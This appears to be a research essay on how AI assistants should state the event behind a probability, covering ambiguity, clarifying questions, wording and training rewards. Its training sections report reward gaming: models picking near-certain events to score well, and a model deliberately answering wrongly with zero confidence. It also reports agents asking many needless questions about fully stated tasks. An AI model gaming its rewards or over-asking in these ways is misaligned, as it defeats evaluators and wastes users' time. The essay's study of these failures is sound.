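The researchers tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B on three sets of questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen ambiguous question got a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The new method averaged 63.3%, against 60.9% for the best method that used answers, and produced between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much text. It still ranked the pair wrongly more than a third of the time. Estimating how likely each reading was, instead of counting versions, made almost no difference to the average.

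An assistant cannot choose a response from an ambiguity score alone, even a perfect one. The four recession readings have the same entropy whether their probabilities are all close to 20% or range from 2% to 90%, but the user needs to hear about the definition only in the second case. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that choose questions by how much uncertainty they would remove. An assistant can notice that a question is open by listing its readings, but it has to forecast each one to find out whether the differences between them matter.

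The list may also leave out the readings that forecasts most often need. Su and Cardie found that models pointed to names shared by several people or things more often than people did, and to ambiguities of scope less often. For example, a question about where fighting took place in the First World War could mean the continent, the front or a single battle. The threshold and place of a forecast are mostly matters of scope. An assistant could reduce this risk by going through the parts of an event specification one at a time, though none of these studies tested this.

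### Does ambiguity depend on what the model knows?

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that a question can be ambiguous for one model and not for another. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film, so the question is ambiguous only for a model that knows both answers. They use "world ambiguity" for the full set of valid answers and "model ambiguity" for the answers that a given model can supply.

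Their method, CircleClar, estimates the second. It prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer to a question. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question several times from scratch. CircleClar keeps the answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The model should abstain if no answers remain, answer if one remains, and ask the user to clarify if several remain.

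The team tested CircleClar on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. It recovered the models' sets of valid answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve comparisons, with the clearest gains on the smaller models. On the team's own carefully checked questions, an older method did better with GPT-5.5.

The argument is right that an assistant can't forecast a reading it has no information about, but the user may still mean that reading. If a model has learned only the GDP definition of a recession, it will answer under CircleClar's rule, and a user who meant the committee's definition will get the wrong number. Stating the definition would show that user the mismatch. The rule also ignores readings that a model can recognise but not forecast, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, an assistant should give the forecast it can make and mention the other reading.

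CircleClar also treats all the surviving answers as equally likely. An assistant using it on the recession question would ask for clarification even if 95% of users meant the same thing. To serve as a rule for forecasts, it would need to weight the answers by likelihood and account for what the user stands to lose.

### The case against asking too often

Clarifying questions delay the answer and can annoy the user, and some users can't answer them. Many people who ask about a recession have never heard of the committee that dates recessions, so asking which definition they prefer only leaves them to solve the assistant's problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an assistant with several tasks for the same person, where each question also takes up attention that the other tasks might need.

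Assistants that are allowed or encouraged to ask questions can ask too many. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes AI agents that turn engineers' written briefs into specifications for design software. Letting the main agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but the agent also asked 45 questions about tasks that the briefs had fully stated. Limiting it to questions about things it had marked as assumptions eliminated the unnecessary questions, but the agent lost three correct results because it didn't ask about some of its assumptions.

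Yadav and colleagues got a similar result when they told gpt-oss-20b, a small model, to check what each figure measured before using it. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but questions to the user rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. Even when clear labels in the data made a question unnecessary, the model asked one 21 times out of 53.

The argument that clarifying questions irritate users has less support than one might expect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. The half who first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences were more satisfied with the assistant. They also checked its answers less carefully, spending an average of 55 seconds reviewing each one, against 81 seconds for the others. When answers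 broke a requirement shown on the screen, they accepted 52% of them unchanged, against 39% for the others.

They were especially likely to accept a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, perhaps because they assumed it must have understood that part. The assistant asked short, relevant questions and tailored its answers to the replies, so we can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. Still, the result suggests that people might check a recession forecast less carefully if the assistant has just asked about the definition, even if it then uses the wrong one.

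The usual reply to all these objections is that stating an assumption adds only one clause. The assistant can answer at once, a user who has no view on the definition can ignore the clause, and a user who meant something else can correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found something similar with REVOIR, which asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct an answer afterwards, because a correction often gave it the same information as a question would have.

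Stating an assumption helps only if the user notices it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the assistant has picked the reading the user meant. Count asking or correcting as a loss of 1, and acting on the wrong event as a loss of 10. If the assistant doesn't state its choice, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10, or 3. If it does, and a share *k* of the users who meant something else notice and correct it, the expected loss is 0.3 × (*k* × 1 + (1 − *k*) × 10), or 3 − 2.7*k*.

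| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pick a reading and don't mention it | 3.00 |
| Ask first | 1.00 |
| State the reading; 90% of mismatched users notice | 0.57 |
| State the reading; 50% of mismatched users notice | 1.65 |

Stating the assumption is better than asking when more than about 74% of the mismatched users notice the mismatch. None of these studies measured that share for forecasts. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had not answered questions reported afterwards that they had noticed the specific mistake in only half of the faulty answers, even though the requirement was on the screen. A recession forecast is different because the user may have no requirement in mind to compare it with, but the result is a reason not to assume that people read every clause.

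Giving several numbers avoids some of this risk, because two different figures are harder to overlook than one definition. But the order may matter if readers act on the first number they see, which the researchers in the mutual-fund study didn't test. In that study, 130 of the 145 answers that showed both versions of a fund led with whichever came first in the data. An assistant should at least lead with the number for the event the user most likely means.

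Asking the user becomes more worthwhile as the most likely reading becomes less probable. If the assistant had only a 30% chance of picking the reading the user meant, stating its choice would have an expected loss of 1.33 even if 90% of the users who meant something else noticed the mismatch, and asking would have a lower expected loss. This assumes the user can answer the question. If they can't, the assistant has taken up their time and still has to choose the event itself.

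## Wording the answer so that the event is clear

An assistant that has chosen an event still has to describe it, usually in a sentence that the user will read once. Stating the event behind a 20% chance of a late flight takes 37 words if all its conditions and its source are included. "There's a 20% chance your flight will be late" takes nine words but doesn't specify the event precisely. A good answer includes more detail than the short version and less than the full one, such as "There's about a 20% chance that tomorrow's 9:40 to Boston will reach the gate at least 15 minutes late."

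### What to state, and where

Every answer should include the outcome, the threshold and the time window. Changing any of these usually changes the probability, and the user can't work them out from the number.

The parts of an event's description don't each need a separate phrase. In the sentence about the Boston flight, "tomorrow's 9:40" identifies the flight and sets the time window. When an outcome either happens or doesn't, the verb can supply the threshold, as in a forecast that a bill will "pass the Senate" or "become law".

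The user should be able to picture the threshold. "At least 0.01 inch of rain" is exact but means little to most people, so an assistant might say "enough rain to measure, which could be one short shower".

People can misread a time period even when it is stated explicitly. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, a review for weather forecasters, cite two studies in which people thought an event was more likely towards the end of a forecast period. In the review's example, people who hear that something might happen this week tend to think it more likely on Friday than on Monday. If the assistant knows that the risk is highest early in the week, it should say so.

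The remaining parts are the place or population, the conditions and the source of truth. An assistant needs to state one of these only if a different choice would change the number enough to matter to the user. With a 3% chance of cancellation, counting a cancelled flight as late raises the risk only from 20% to 22.4%, so the assistant can usually omit whether cancellations count. But if heavy snow raises the chance of cancellation to 30%, and the chance of a delay to 50% if the flight operates, the chance that the flight is late or cancelled is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50, or 65%. An answer of "50%" would mislead someone who has to be in Boston that day.

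The description of the event should follow the number in the same sentence. Users can easily skip a definition that comes later, or lose it by forwarding only the first sentence. Ripberger and colleagues similarly advise forecasters who use words such as "likely" to put a number in or right next to the phrase. An important condition probably works better before the number, as in "If the flight isn't cancelled, there's a 50% chance...", because a reader who sees the number first may take it as the whole answer. This is a guess about how people read, but it would be easy to test. The assistant can usually leave out the source until the user asks, unless the figure is someone else's, such as a market price.

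Writers can also accidentally change the event while improving a sentence. Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting the number before any probability words when comprehension is especially important. Their example starts with a 20% to 30% chance of severe thunderstorms but ends with a 20% to 30% chance of thunderstorms, which are far more common than severe ones. Another example gives a 2% chance of tornadoes in the Oklahoma City metro area, then explains it as a tornado "within 25 miles of your location" on 1 in 50 days like today. For someone at the edge of the metro area, much of that 25-mile circle lies outside the metro area, so the 2% refers to two different events.

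### How much explanations help

Researchers have mostly tested wording on forecasts of rain. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and two colleagues reported three experiments in 2009 with more than 450 college students. In the first, each student saw a low or high chance of rain with an icon, such as a cloud, a pie chart or a bar graph. The students answered questions about how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the area. The correct answer to both was "can't tell from this forecast", but only 43% of students got both right. The others were more likely to say they would wear a hooded jacket or carry an umbrella, so this misreading may affect behaviour more than answers to the umbrella question in the five-city survey suggested.

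In the third experiment, some students saw the usual forecast, some also saw the chance of no rain, and the rest saw a pie chart beneath the forecast. This time 52% answered correctly, and errors were significantly less likely among those who saw the chance of no rain. Joslyn suggests that people make the mistake because it is easier to settle on one outcome than to weigh several. That would explain why mentioning the other outcome helped, even though it didn't define the event. Mentioning it can't clear up the confusion between one place and a whole area, because "a 20% chance of rain and an 80% chance of no rain" doesn't specify where the rain has to fall.

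Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed a longer explanation for rain forecasts. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain would include a note that the percentage doesn't describe the duration, area or amount of rain, and that on three out of every ten occasions when meteorologists make this forecast, there is at least "a trace of rain" the next day. They expected this to be an easy way to reduce misunderstandings, but they didn't test it.

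Their explanation has two gaps. It rules out one mistake about the area without specifying where the rain has to fall. It also sets the threshold at "a trace", a term American meteorologists use for an amount too small to measure, so it doesn't match the official event. "There's a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at your house tomorrow" is much shorter than the whole 50-word forecast and defines the event more fully, though it doesn't include a reference class.

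Explanations have often helped only slightly. Gigerenzer and colleagues judged from their respondents in Milan that warnings on Italian websites against common misreadings had "only limited impact", but this is weak evidence because many respondents may never have seen the websites. *Not as gloomy as we thought* concludes more broadly that attempts to clarify the reference class with different formats and explanations had produced "only slight, if any, improvements". It cites four studies, but they include few direct tests of an explanation. Gigerenzer and colleagues didn't compare forecast wordings, and Murphy and colleagues mainly compared numbers with words.

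In Juanchich and Sirota's 2016 experiments, naming the reference class helped only when the forecast also specified the target area. An assistant that adds "on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow" without specifying a place may therefore do little to make the forecast clearer.

Results are also modest because people don't seem to look for the event. *Not as gloomy as we thought* cites an experiment by Joslyn's group in which people explained a forecast in their own words. Only 23 of 169 responses addressed which event was uncertain.

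Ripberger and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that the "vast majority" of people understood the forecast when Juanchich and Sirota offered an easier correct answer in 2018, though the figure was at most 67%. They also say the correct reading of a chance of rain is rain "somewhere in the forecast area", which is the mistake most people made in Eugene. The review's general conclusions don't depend on these details. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, concludes that average people can use probabilities if communicators present them carefully, and that probabilities generally improve decisions.

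A clear description of the event will probably help some users and make no difference to others. It is still worth ten extra words, because users who care about the definition can see it, and anyone can later check whether the event happened.

### Counting patients

People who communicate medical risks often use natural frequencies, which are counts such as "3 in 10 patients". Ripberger and colleagues found no consistent advantage for frequencies over percentages across the studies they reviewed. They cite Evans and colleagues (2000), who found that the format made little difference unless it helped people picture one group inside a larger one. They also cite Neace and colleagues (2008), who found that frequencies reduced errors but that most of the advantage disappeared once they controlled for the reference class.

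The word "patients" therefore seems to be the useful part of "3 in 10 patients". "30% of patients who take this drug" also makes clear who is being counted, but "a 3 in 10 chance of nausea" doesn't. The patients in the Prozac case could have misread "a 3 in 10 chance of a sexual problem" just as they misread the percentage.

The format of a frequency can affect how worried people feel. In one study that Ripberger and colleagues cite, pregnant women perceived a risk as higher when it was written as "1 in X" than as an equivalent fraction with a larger denominator, although they understood both equally well. Ripberger and colleagues nevertheless recommend that weather forecasters use "1 in 5" rather than "20 in 100". For someone choosing a treatment, counts out of the same number, such as 100, seem better because they make two risks easy to compare. Many studies also support icon arrays, which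 are pictures of perhaps 100 small figures with some shaded. An assistant could draw one if it would help the user.

### Probability words

A word such as "likely" specifies neither the number nor the event. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that two people often have very different numbers in mind for the same word. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested how closely 1,202 people agreed with a scheme that gives each probability word a numerical range. They agreed more closely when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone.

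Models interpret words such as "unlikely" and "possible" somewhat differently from people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven such expressions, and compared the answers with a synthesis of 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but tended to give higher numbers for all except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. If a model also uses "unlikely" this way when it writes, a patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will tend to infer a lower risk than the model meant. The models were older than today's leading ones, and the experiment did not apply the expressions to real events.

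The outcome also affects how people read a probability word. Ripberger and colleagues describe a "severity effect", in which people infer a higher probability from the same word when the outcome is worse. They also report that people asked what "can" happen tend to think of the most extreme possibilities. An assistant that writes "delays can reach two hours" may therefore lead a traveller to plan for a two-hour delay without telling them how likely any delay is.

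### Three answers rewritten

The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose an assistant is about to tell a traveller, "There's a 20% chance your flight will be late." If it knows nothing about the traveller's plans, it could write:

> There's about a 20% chance that tomorrow's 9:40 to Boston will reach the gate at least 15 minutes late.

The answer includes "reach the gate" because "late" could refer to departure. It includes "at least 15 minutes" because the chance of a delay of any length is 35%, and "tomorrow's 9:40" because an airline may fly the route several times a day. "About" marks the figure as an estimate. The answer leaves out the parking brake, the bureau's records and the 3% chance of cancellation because none of these is likely to change an ordinary traveller's plans.

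If the traveller has mentioned a connection that they will miss if the flight is more than 40 minutes late, the assistant should forecast that instead:

> There's about a 15% chance that you'll miss your connection because tomorrow's 9:40 is cancelled or arrives more than 40 minutes late.

Suppose the chance of such a delay is 12% if the flight operates. The answer should now include cancellation, because that would also make the traveller miss the connection. Including it raises the probability to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.12, or about 15%. The phrase "miss your connection" also helps the traveller see why the assistant chose 40 minutes.

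The next example is "There's a 30% chance of nausea with this drug." An assistant with data from a trial could write:

> In the main trial, about 30 of every 100 people who took this drug felt sick at least once in the first month, compared with about 10 of every 100 who took a placebo. If you're similar to the people in the trial, your chance is about 30%.

| Added wording | Reason |
|---|---|
| "of every 100 people who took this drug" | A patient could otherwise take 30% as a share of days or doses |
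| "at least once" | One bad morning counts, so the figure may sound worse than most patients' experience |
| "in the first month" | A longer period could include more people who feel sick |
| "10 of every 100 who took a placebo" | Some people would have felt sick without the drug |
| "If you're similar to the people in the trial" | A figure for a group becomes a forecast for one person only under this assumption |

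The placebo figure matters most for someone deciding whether to take the drug. Since 10 in 100 people felt sick on a placebo, the drug adds about 20 in 100, but the original answer can easily sound as if the drug makes 30% of people sick. A patient worried about having to stop treatment needs the probability of a different event, such as nausea severe enough to make people stop taking the drug.

Finally, suppose the assistant's draft is "There's a 30% chance of job cuts at your company." It could become:

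> There's about a 30% chance that your company will announce by the end of June that it's cutting at least 5% of its staff, and about a 70% chance that it won't. The chance that you'll lose your own job in such a cut is much lower, perhaps 3%.

The new answer specifies an announcement because a company may spread the cuts themselves over many months. It sets a threshold of 5% because a large company may cut a few jobs at almost any time. It includes a date so that the user does not assume the forecast covers the whole year.

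A user could take the original answer to mean that 30% of jobs will go. Adding the 70% chance of no such announcement makes that misreading harder, and applies Joslyn's finding to an outcome that is itself a percentage. Both numbers must refer to the same event. "A 70% chance that nobody will lose their job" would be wrong, because it ignores cuts of less than 5%. Ripberger and colleagues illustrate positive and negative framing with a 90% chance of sunny skies and a 10% chance of freezing drizzle, which add up to 100% and so leave no chance of an ordinary cloudy day.

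The last sentence of the answer describes the event the user probably cares about most. If the average cut in such an announcement is 10% of staff and everyone is equally at risk, the user's chance of losing their job this way is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%. An assistant that knows the user's role or department might give a different figure.

### Length and false exactness

Precise criteria make answers longer and can make a rough guess look like a careful calculation. Users may trust a 20% estimate more than they should because the same sentence contains "9:40" and "15 minutes". The added length could make this worse, since Petridis and colleagues cite research in which longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

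The flight answer grew from nine words to 19, which is worthwhile because the user now knows what "late" means. The drug answer grew much more, but a patient would want most of the added information anyway. Length becomes a problem when an assistant also lists exceptions that hardly affect the probability, because a user may then overlook the threshold. The assistant can leave those exceptions for a follow-up question.

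Too much exactness is more of a worry in the probability than in the event. "Somewhere between 10% and 30%" can be an honest forecast of a delay of at least 15 minutes, even though the threshold is exact. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people interpret numbers. Listeners usually treat round numbers, including multiples of five, as approximate, while a number like 52 implies precision. Unnecessary precision can also come across as pedantic. An assistant with a rough estimate should therefore write "about 20%" rather than "21.3%", without making the event any vaguer.

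A range can also show that a probability is rough. Ripberger and colleagues recommend ranges when a single estimate isn't available or appropriate, although they cite a study in which many people were unsure how to interpret the values within a range. An assistant must not use a range as a substitute for defining the event. In the flight example, "an 8% to 35% chance of being late" would run from the chance of an hour's delay to the chance of any delay. A user might think the assistant was very unsure, when it had a good estimate for each.

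An assistant can also be too exact about the event. If it knows only that flights on a route are "often late", giving a probability for delays of at least 15 minutes suggests that it has data for that threshold. It should still choose a threshold, so that the user knows what the probability refers to, but it should say that the probability is a guess.

### What developers' guidelines ask for

The guidelines that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their models discuss uncertainty mainly as a matter of honesty. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Neither heading mentions defining the event behind a probability, but if a model chooses a threshold that the user didn't supply, that threshold is an assumption, and the second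 guideline gives the model some reason to state it.

OpenAI's August 2026 update to the document clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The announced changes don't include a rule about defining events.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. An essay on the constitution, *Model Integrity and Character*, quotes its description of honesty, under which Claude should try to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". This standard applies most naturally to stated confidence. It also covers forecasts, but it doesn't specify how to word them.

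A model could try to follow all these principles and still say "There's a 20% chance your flight will be late." That answer expresses uncertainty, and the 20% might be well calibrated for a 15-minute delay. But the traveller would not know what length of delay the model meant, and nobody could check the calibration without choosing a threshold. A developer could address this with a short instruction, such as "When you give the probability of an event, say what would count as the event and by when."

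## Training a model to name the event

A written instruction may be enough for a capable model, but a developer who needs the behaviour to be reliable will probably want to train the model. Rewarding accurate probabilities can improve the model's forecasts, but it doesn't teach the model to tell users what those forecasts refer to.

### Why forecasting practice isn't enough

Forecasting exercises usually start from events that other people have defined. *Forecast-Dojo*, released in September 2026, is built from 1,568 settled Polymarket events. Its prompt includes the resolution criteria and an instruction to begin by reading them exactly, because a "forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning". The program scores only the numbers in the reply, so the model gets no credit for describing the event.

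The exercises also leave out some questions whose criteria failed to produce a clear yes or no. The researchers labelled an outcome yes if its final price was at least 99 cents and no if it was at most 1 cent. A market that settled between those prices, as Kalshi's market on Cardi B's Super Bowl performance did, would have no label.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, to imitate a larger model's research on 1,028 past events. Its Brier score on later events fell from 0.924 to 0.749, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. On yes-or-no events, it fell from about 0.35 to 0.27 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, still slightly worse than always answering 50%. The trained model also used its search and calculation tools more than twice as often as before. It had learned to research events more thoroughly, but it was always given the event specifications and had no practice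 writing them.

### Vague questions teach the model an average

Suppose a developer instead trains a model on questions as users ask them, and graders decide afterwards whether each flight was "late". In the example from the first section, there is a 35% chance of any delay and an 8% chance of a delay of at least an hour. The grader is equally likely to count any delay as late or only delays of at least an hour, and the model can't tell which grader it will get.

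If the model says *q*, its expected Brier score is

0.5 × [0.35(1 − *q*)² + 0.65*q*²] + 0.5 × [0.08(1 − *q*)² + 0.92*q*²]

This simplifies to 0.215(1 − *q*)² + 0.785*q*², which equals 0.169 + (*q* − 0.215)². The first term doesn't depend on *q*, so the model gets its best score when *q* is 21.5%.

That answer passes a calibration check. Of 1,000 such flights, the graders would mark 175 of the first 500 and 40 of the other 500 as late, a total of 215, or 21.5%. But the answer is 13.5 percentage points too low for a traveller who cares about any delay, and 13.5 points too high for one who cares only about delays of an hour or more.

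Better forecasting doesn't solve this problem, because a perfect forecaster would also say 21.5%. Naming an event doesn't help the model either, because the graders ignore its wording. They give "a 21.5% chance of a delay of at least an hour" the same score as "a 21.5% chance of being late". If the developer also penalizes long replies, training will tend to remove the words that specify the event.

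The developer could tell every grader to use a threshold of 15 minutes. The model would then learn to say 20%, the right probability for that event, but the grading still wouldn't reward it for mentioning the threshold. Users would be like people who hear a chance of rain without knowing the official definition.

### Free choice teaches the model to pick easy events

The developer could let the model state its own event and score the probability against that event. This removes the averaging problem, but the model can then improve its score by choosing an event whose probability is closer to 0 or 1, because an honest forecast of an event with probability *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) under the Brier formula in the first section.

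| Event the model states | Probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Any delay | 35% | 0.23 |
| A delay of at least 15 minutes | 20% | 0.16 |
| A delay of at least an hour | 8% | 0.07 |
| A delay of at least four hours | 2% | 0.02 |

The model can score just as well by choosing a near-certain event. If there is a 98% chance that the plane will arrive sometime tomorrow, a 98% forecast for that event also scores 0.02. The model doesn't need to plan this, because training makes answers that scored well more common.

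In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in training on stated confidence, where the model chooses an answer rather than an event. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model, a small one called Qwen 2.5 3B, had to answer questions and state its confidence. When the reward was the Brier score alone, it got almost every question wrong, including easy maths problems that it answered correctly 95% of the time when rewarded for correctness. It could give replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which are wrong but perfectly calibrated.

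In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proposed adding one point for a correct answer as a remedy. If a model has a chance *p* of being right and states it honestly, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². The answer most likely to be right earns the highest expected reward, so failing on purpose doesn't help. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, training with this reward gave an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.03 on a reading test, compared with 0.37 when the model was rewarded only for correctness. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

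The balance between the two parts of the reward affects accuracy. When Tan and colleagues doubled the Brier penalty, the expected reward became *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative when *p* is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores better, because it earns zero. On a similar reading test, accuracy with the doubled penalty was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when only correctness was rewarded. With the original balance, accuracy hardly changed from that baseline.

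### Holding the event to the user's question

These experiments suggest an untested reward for forecasts. The model would earn a bonus if its event fits what the user asked, and the Brier score for that event would be subtracted whether or not it fits. With a bonus of 1, an honest forecast of a fitting event earns at least 0.75 on average, because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25, while a forecast of an event that doesn't fit earns at most zero.

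The judge of fit will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the user means any delay, and the judge always accepts that event but also accepts the four-hour one with probability *e*. With a bonus of 1, the user's event scores 1 − 0.23 on average and the four-hour event scores *e* − 0.02, so switching to the four-hour event raises the average score only if the judge wrongly accepts it more than about 79% of the time. With a bonus of 0.25, that threshold falls to about 17%. A large bonus therefore makes the training less sensitive to a poor judge.

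Another problem is that a judge that answers only yes or no might reasonably accept "any delay", "at least 15 minutes" and "at least an hour" as ordinary meanings of "late". The model would then favour "at least an hour", because that reading gives the lowest Brier score. The developer can prevent this by fixing which event the user means before training, or by giving a larger bonus for readings that users are more likely to mean.

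Making a claim easier to satisfy is sometimes acceptable. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes a method that rewrites uncertain claims in less specific terms, and reports that models became more accurate as they became less specific. That can help someone who asks when a bridge opened and only needs the decade. But a traveller with only 40 minutes to spare can't use a forecast about four-hour delays, however reliable it is.

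### Methods and what has been tested

Developers could teach a model to name the events behind its probabilities in several ways. Researchers have tested each on a related skill, but using them for this purpose is still a proposal.

| Method | What the developer needs | Closest tested use |
|---|---|---|
| Example replies | Questions with well-specified answers | Matching hedges to a model's uncertainty |
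| Pairs of replies | A better and a worse reply to each question | Choosing whether to ask or answer |
| Grading with a rubric | A list of criteria and a model to apply it | Asking about incomplete software requests |
| Practice dialogues | Complete requests with details removed | Asking about images and financial tables |
| Rewards from settled events | Records that can settle whatever event the model states | Forecasting events defined by others |

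### Example replies

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. To make an example, the developer takes a user's question, chooses the event that fits it, gets a forecast for that event, and writes the reply. The forecast has to come after the choice of event. If a writer adds a threshold such as "at least 15 minutes" to an existing answer, the model will learn to attach thresholds to probabilities that weren't forecast for them.

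Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built examples in a similar order. They sampled ten answers from a model for each trivia question and measured how often the others were consistent with a given answer. They then added a matching hedge to the answer, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%, and trained the model on the hedged answers. On a measure where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the model's uncertainty and 1 means a perfect match, three models' scores rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. One model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions.

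Those results came from hedges woven into the sentence. A fixed phrase at the end, such as "It is likely", scored lower, at 0.59 to 0.73. The researchers suggest that models learn natural phrasing more easily. If the same is true of event specifications, a threshold stated in the main sentence would be easier to learn than a separate definition.

Imitation can teach the form of a behaviour without teaching when to use it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained on 3,000 examples of questions about incomplete software requests. The model often asked about details already in the request, and it used generic templates instead of adapting its questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,300 dialogues that demonstrated clarification. Its answers to questions about financial tables improved, but it never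 asked any questions.

A model trained on example forecasts might define a delay as "at least 15 minutes" for every flight. The examples should therefore include the same question from users with different needs. A traveller with a tight connection should get a different threshold and a different probability than a traveller who is going home.

### Pairs of replies

In preference training, the developer shows the model two replies to the same question and marks one as better. Training then makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. A pair might consist of "There's a 20% chance your flight will be late" and "There's a 20% chance your flight will be at least 15 minutes late", with the second marked as better.

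If the better reply is always longer, the model may learn only to write more. In some pairs, the shorter reply should therefore be the better one because the longer one includes exceptions that don't matter. In others, both replies should be equally long and precise, but only one should describe the event the user needs. For the traveller with a 40-minute margin, a reply that gives the probability of a delay of more than 40 minutes should be rated above one that gives the probability of a delay of more than four hours.

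The closest tested use of contrasting pairs is in training models to ask for clarification. An earlier method, ACT, trains on pairs that contrast actions such as asking and answering. Li and colleagues quote a score of 0.681 for ACT's answer accuracy, against 0.795 for their own method, but the two used different models and test procedures. They also point out that a fixed set of pairs can't adapt as the model changes. After a few rounds of training, the model may make mistakes that none of the pairs contain.

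### Grading with a rubric

A developer can score replies during training by giving another model a rubric, a list of things to check. To teach a model to specify events, the developer should keep this rubric separate from the accuracy score. The grader would check whether the reply states the event clearly and whether the event fits the question, without knowing the outcome. Otherwise, a reply that leaves out a threshold could score well because its forecast happened to be right.

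*Asking What Matters* uses rubric-style rewards in reinforcement learning to address the templates and redundant questions left by imitation training. Models learn whatever the rubric measures, so its design matters. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which concerns questions about images, a clarifying question earns part of its reward for following patterns such as "what" or "which" and including a keyword such as "country" or "city". This wording is easy to check, but a question could contain all the right words and still be useless.

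For forecasts, the main danger is that the model learns to add boilerplate. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of the six parts of an event specification. "There's about a 20% chance that tomorrow's 9:40 to Boston will reach the gate at least 15 minutes late" covers the outcome, threshold, place and time window, so it gets four points. Adding "provided that it isn't cancelled or diverted, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics" raises the score to six, though few travellers need either clause. A model trained on this rubric would recite conditions and sources in every answer.

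A better rubric would give a point for each part that matters to this user and subtract half a point for each one that doesn't. The short reply would then get four points and the long one three. In heavy snow, with a 30% chance of cancellation, the condition would matter, so a reply that included it without the source would get five. The grader needs to know how much each part changes the probability, so the developer has to supply forecasts for the alternatives. This takes more work than a checklist, but a grader using a checklist can't tell a useful condition from padding.

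Even with a good rubric, a grader can't tell from a single reply whether the model estimated the probability for the event it named. If the model gives a 20% chance of a delay past one threshold, and also gives 20% for a delay of at least an hour, the threshold in its first answer probably didn't affect the number. A developer could have the model forecast several thresholds during training and penalize probabilities that don't change with the threshold.

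### Practice dialogues

Sometimes the assistant has to ask the user which event they mean. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions about image requests. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into small facts, removed up to 15 of them and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model then questioned a simulated user, which was another model that had the full description but answered only what it was asked. The reward was the share of the removed facts that appeared in the first model's final description.

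When the model could ask one question for each missing fact, training raised the share of those facts it recovered from 28% to 78%. When it couldn't ask questions, the trained and untrained versions both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

The training also helped real users. In a study with 76 people, the trained model produced images slightly closer to the target, and people answered an average of 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9. Each round was about a minute and a half shorter, even though the model's questions were about 21 words longer. However, in simulations where the trained model controlled when to stop asking questions, it tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing information.

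Finished forecasting questions could provide the same kind of practice. A developer could take "Will the US unemployment rate reach 5.0% in 2027?", remove the threshold and the year, and rewrite it as "Will unemployment get bad?" The developer would then reward the model for recovering the original event.

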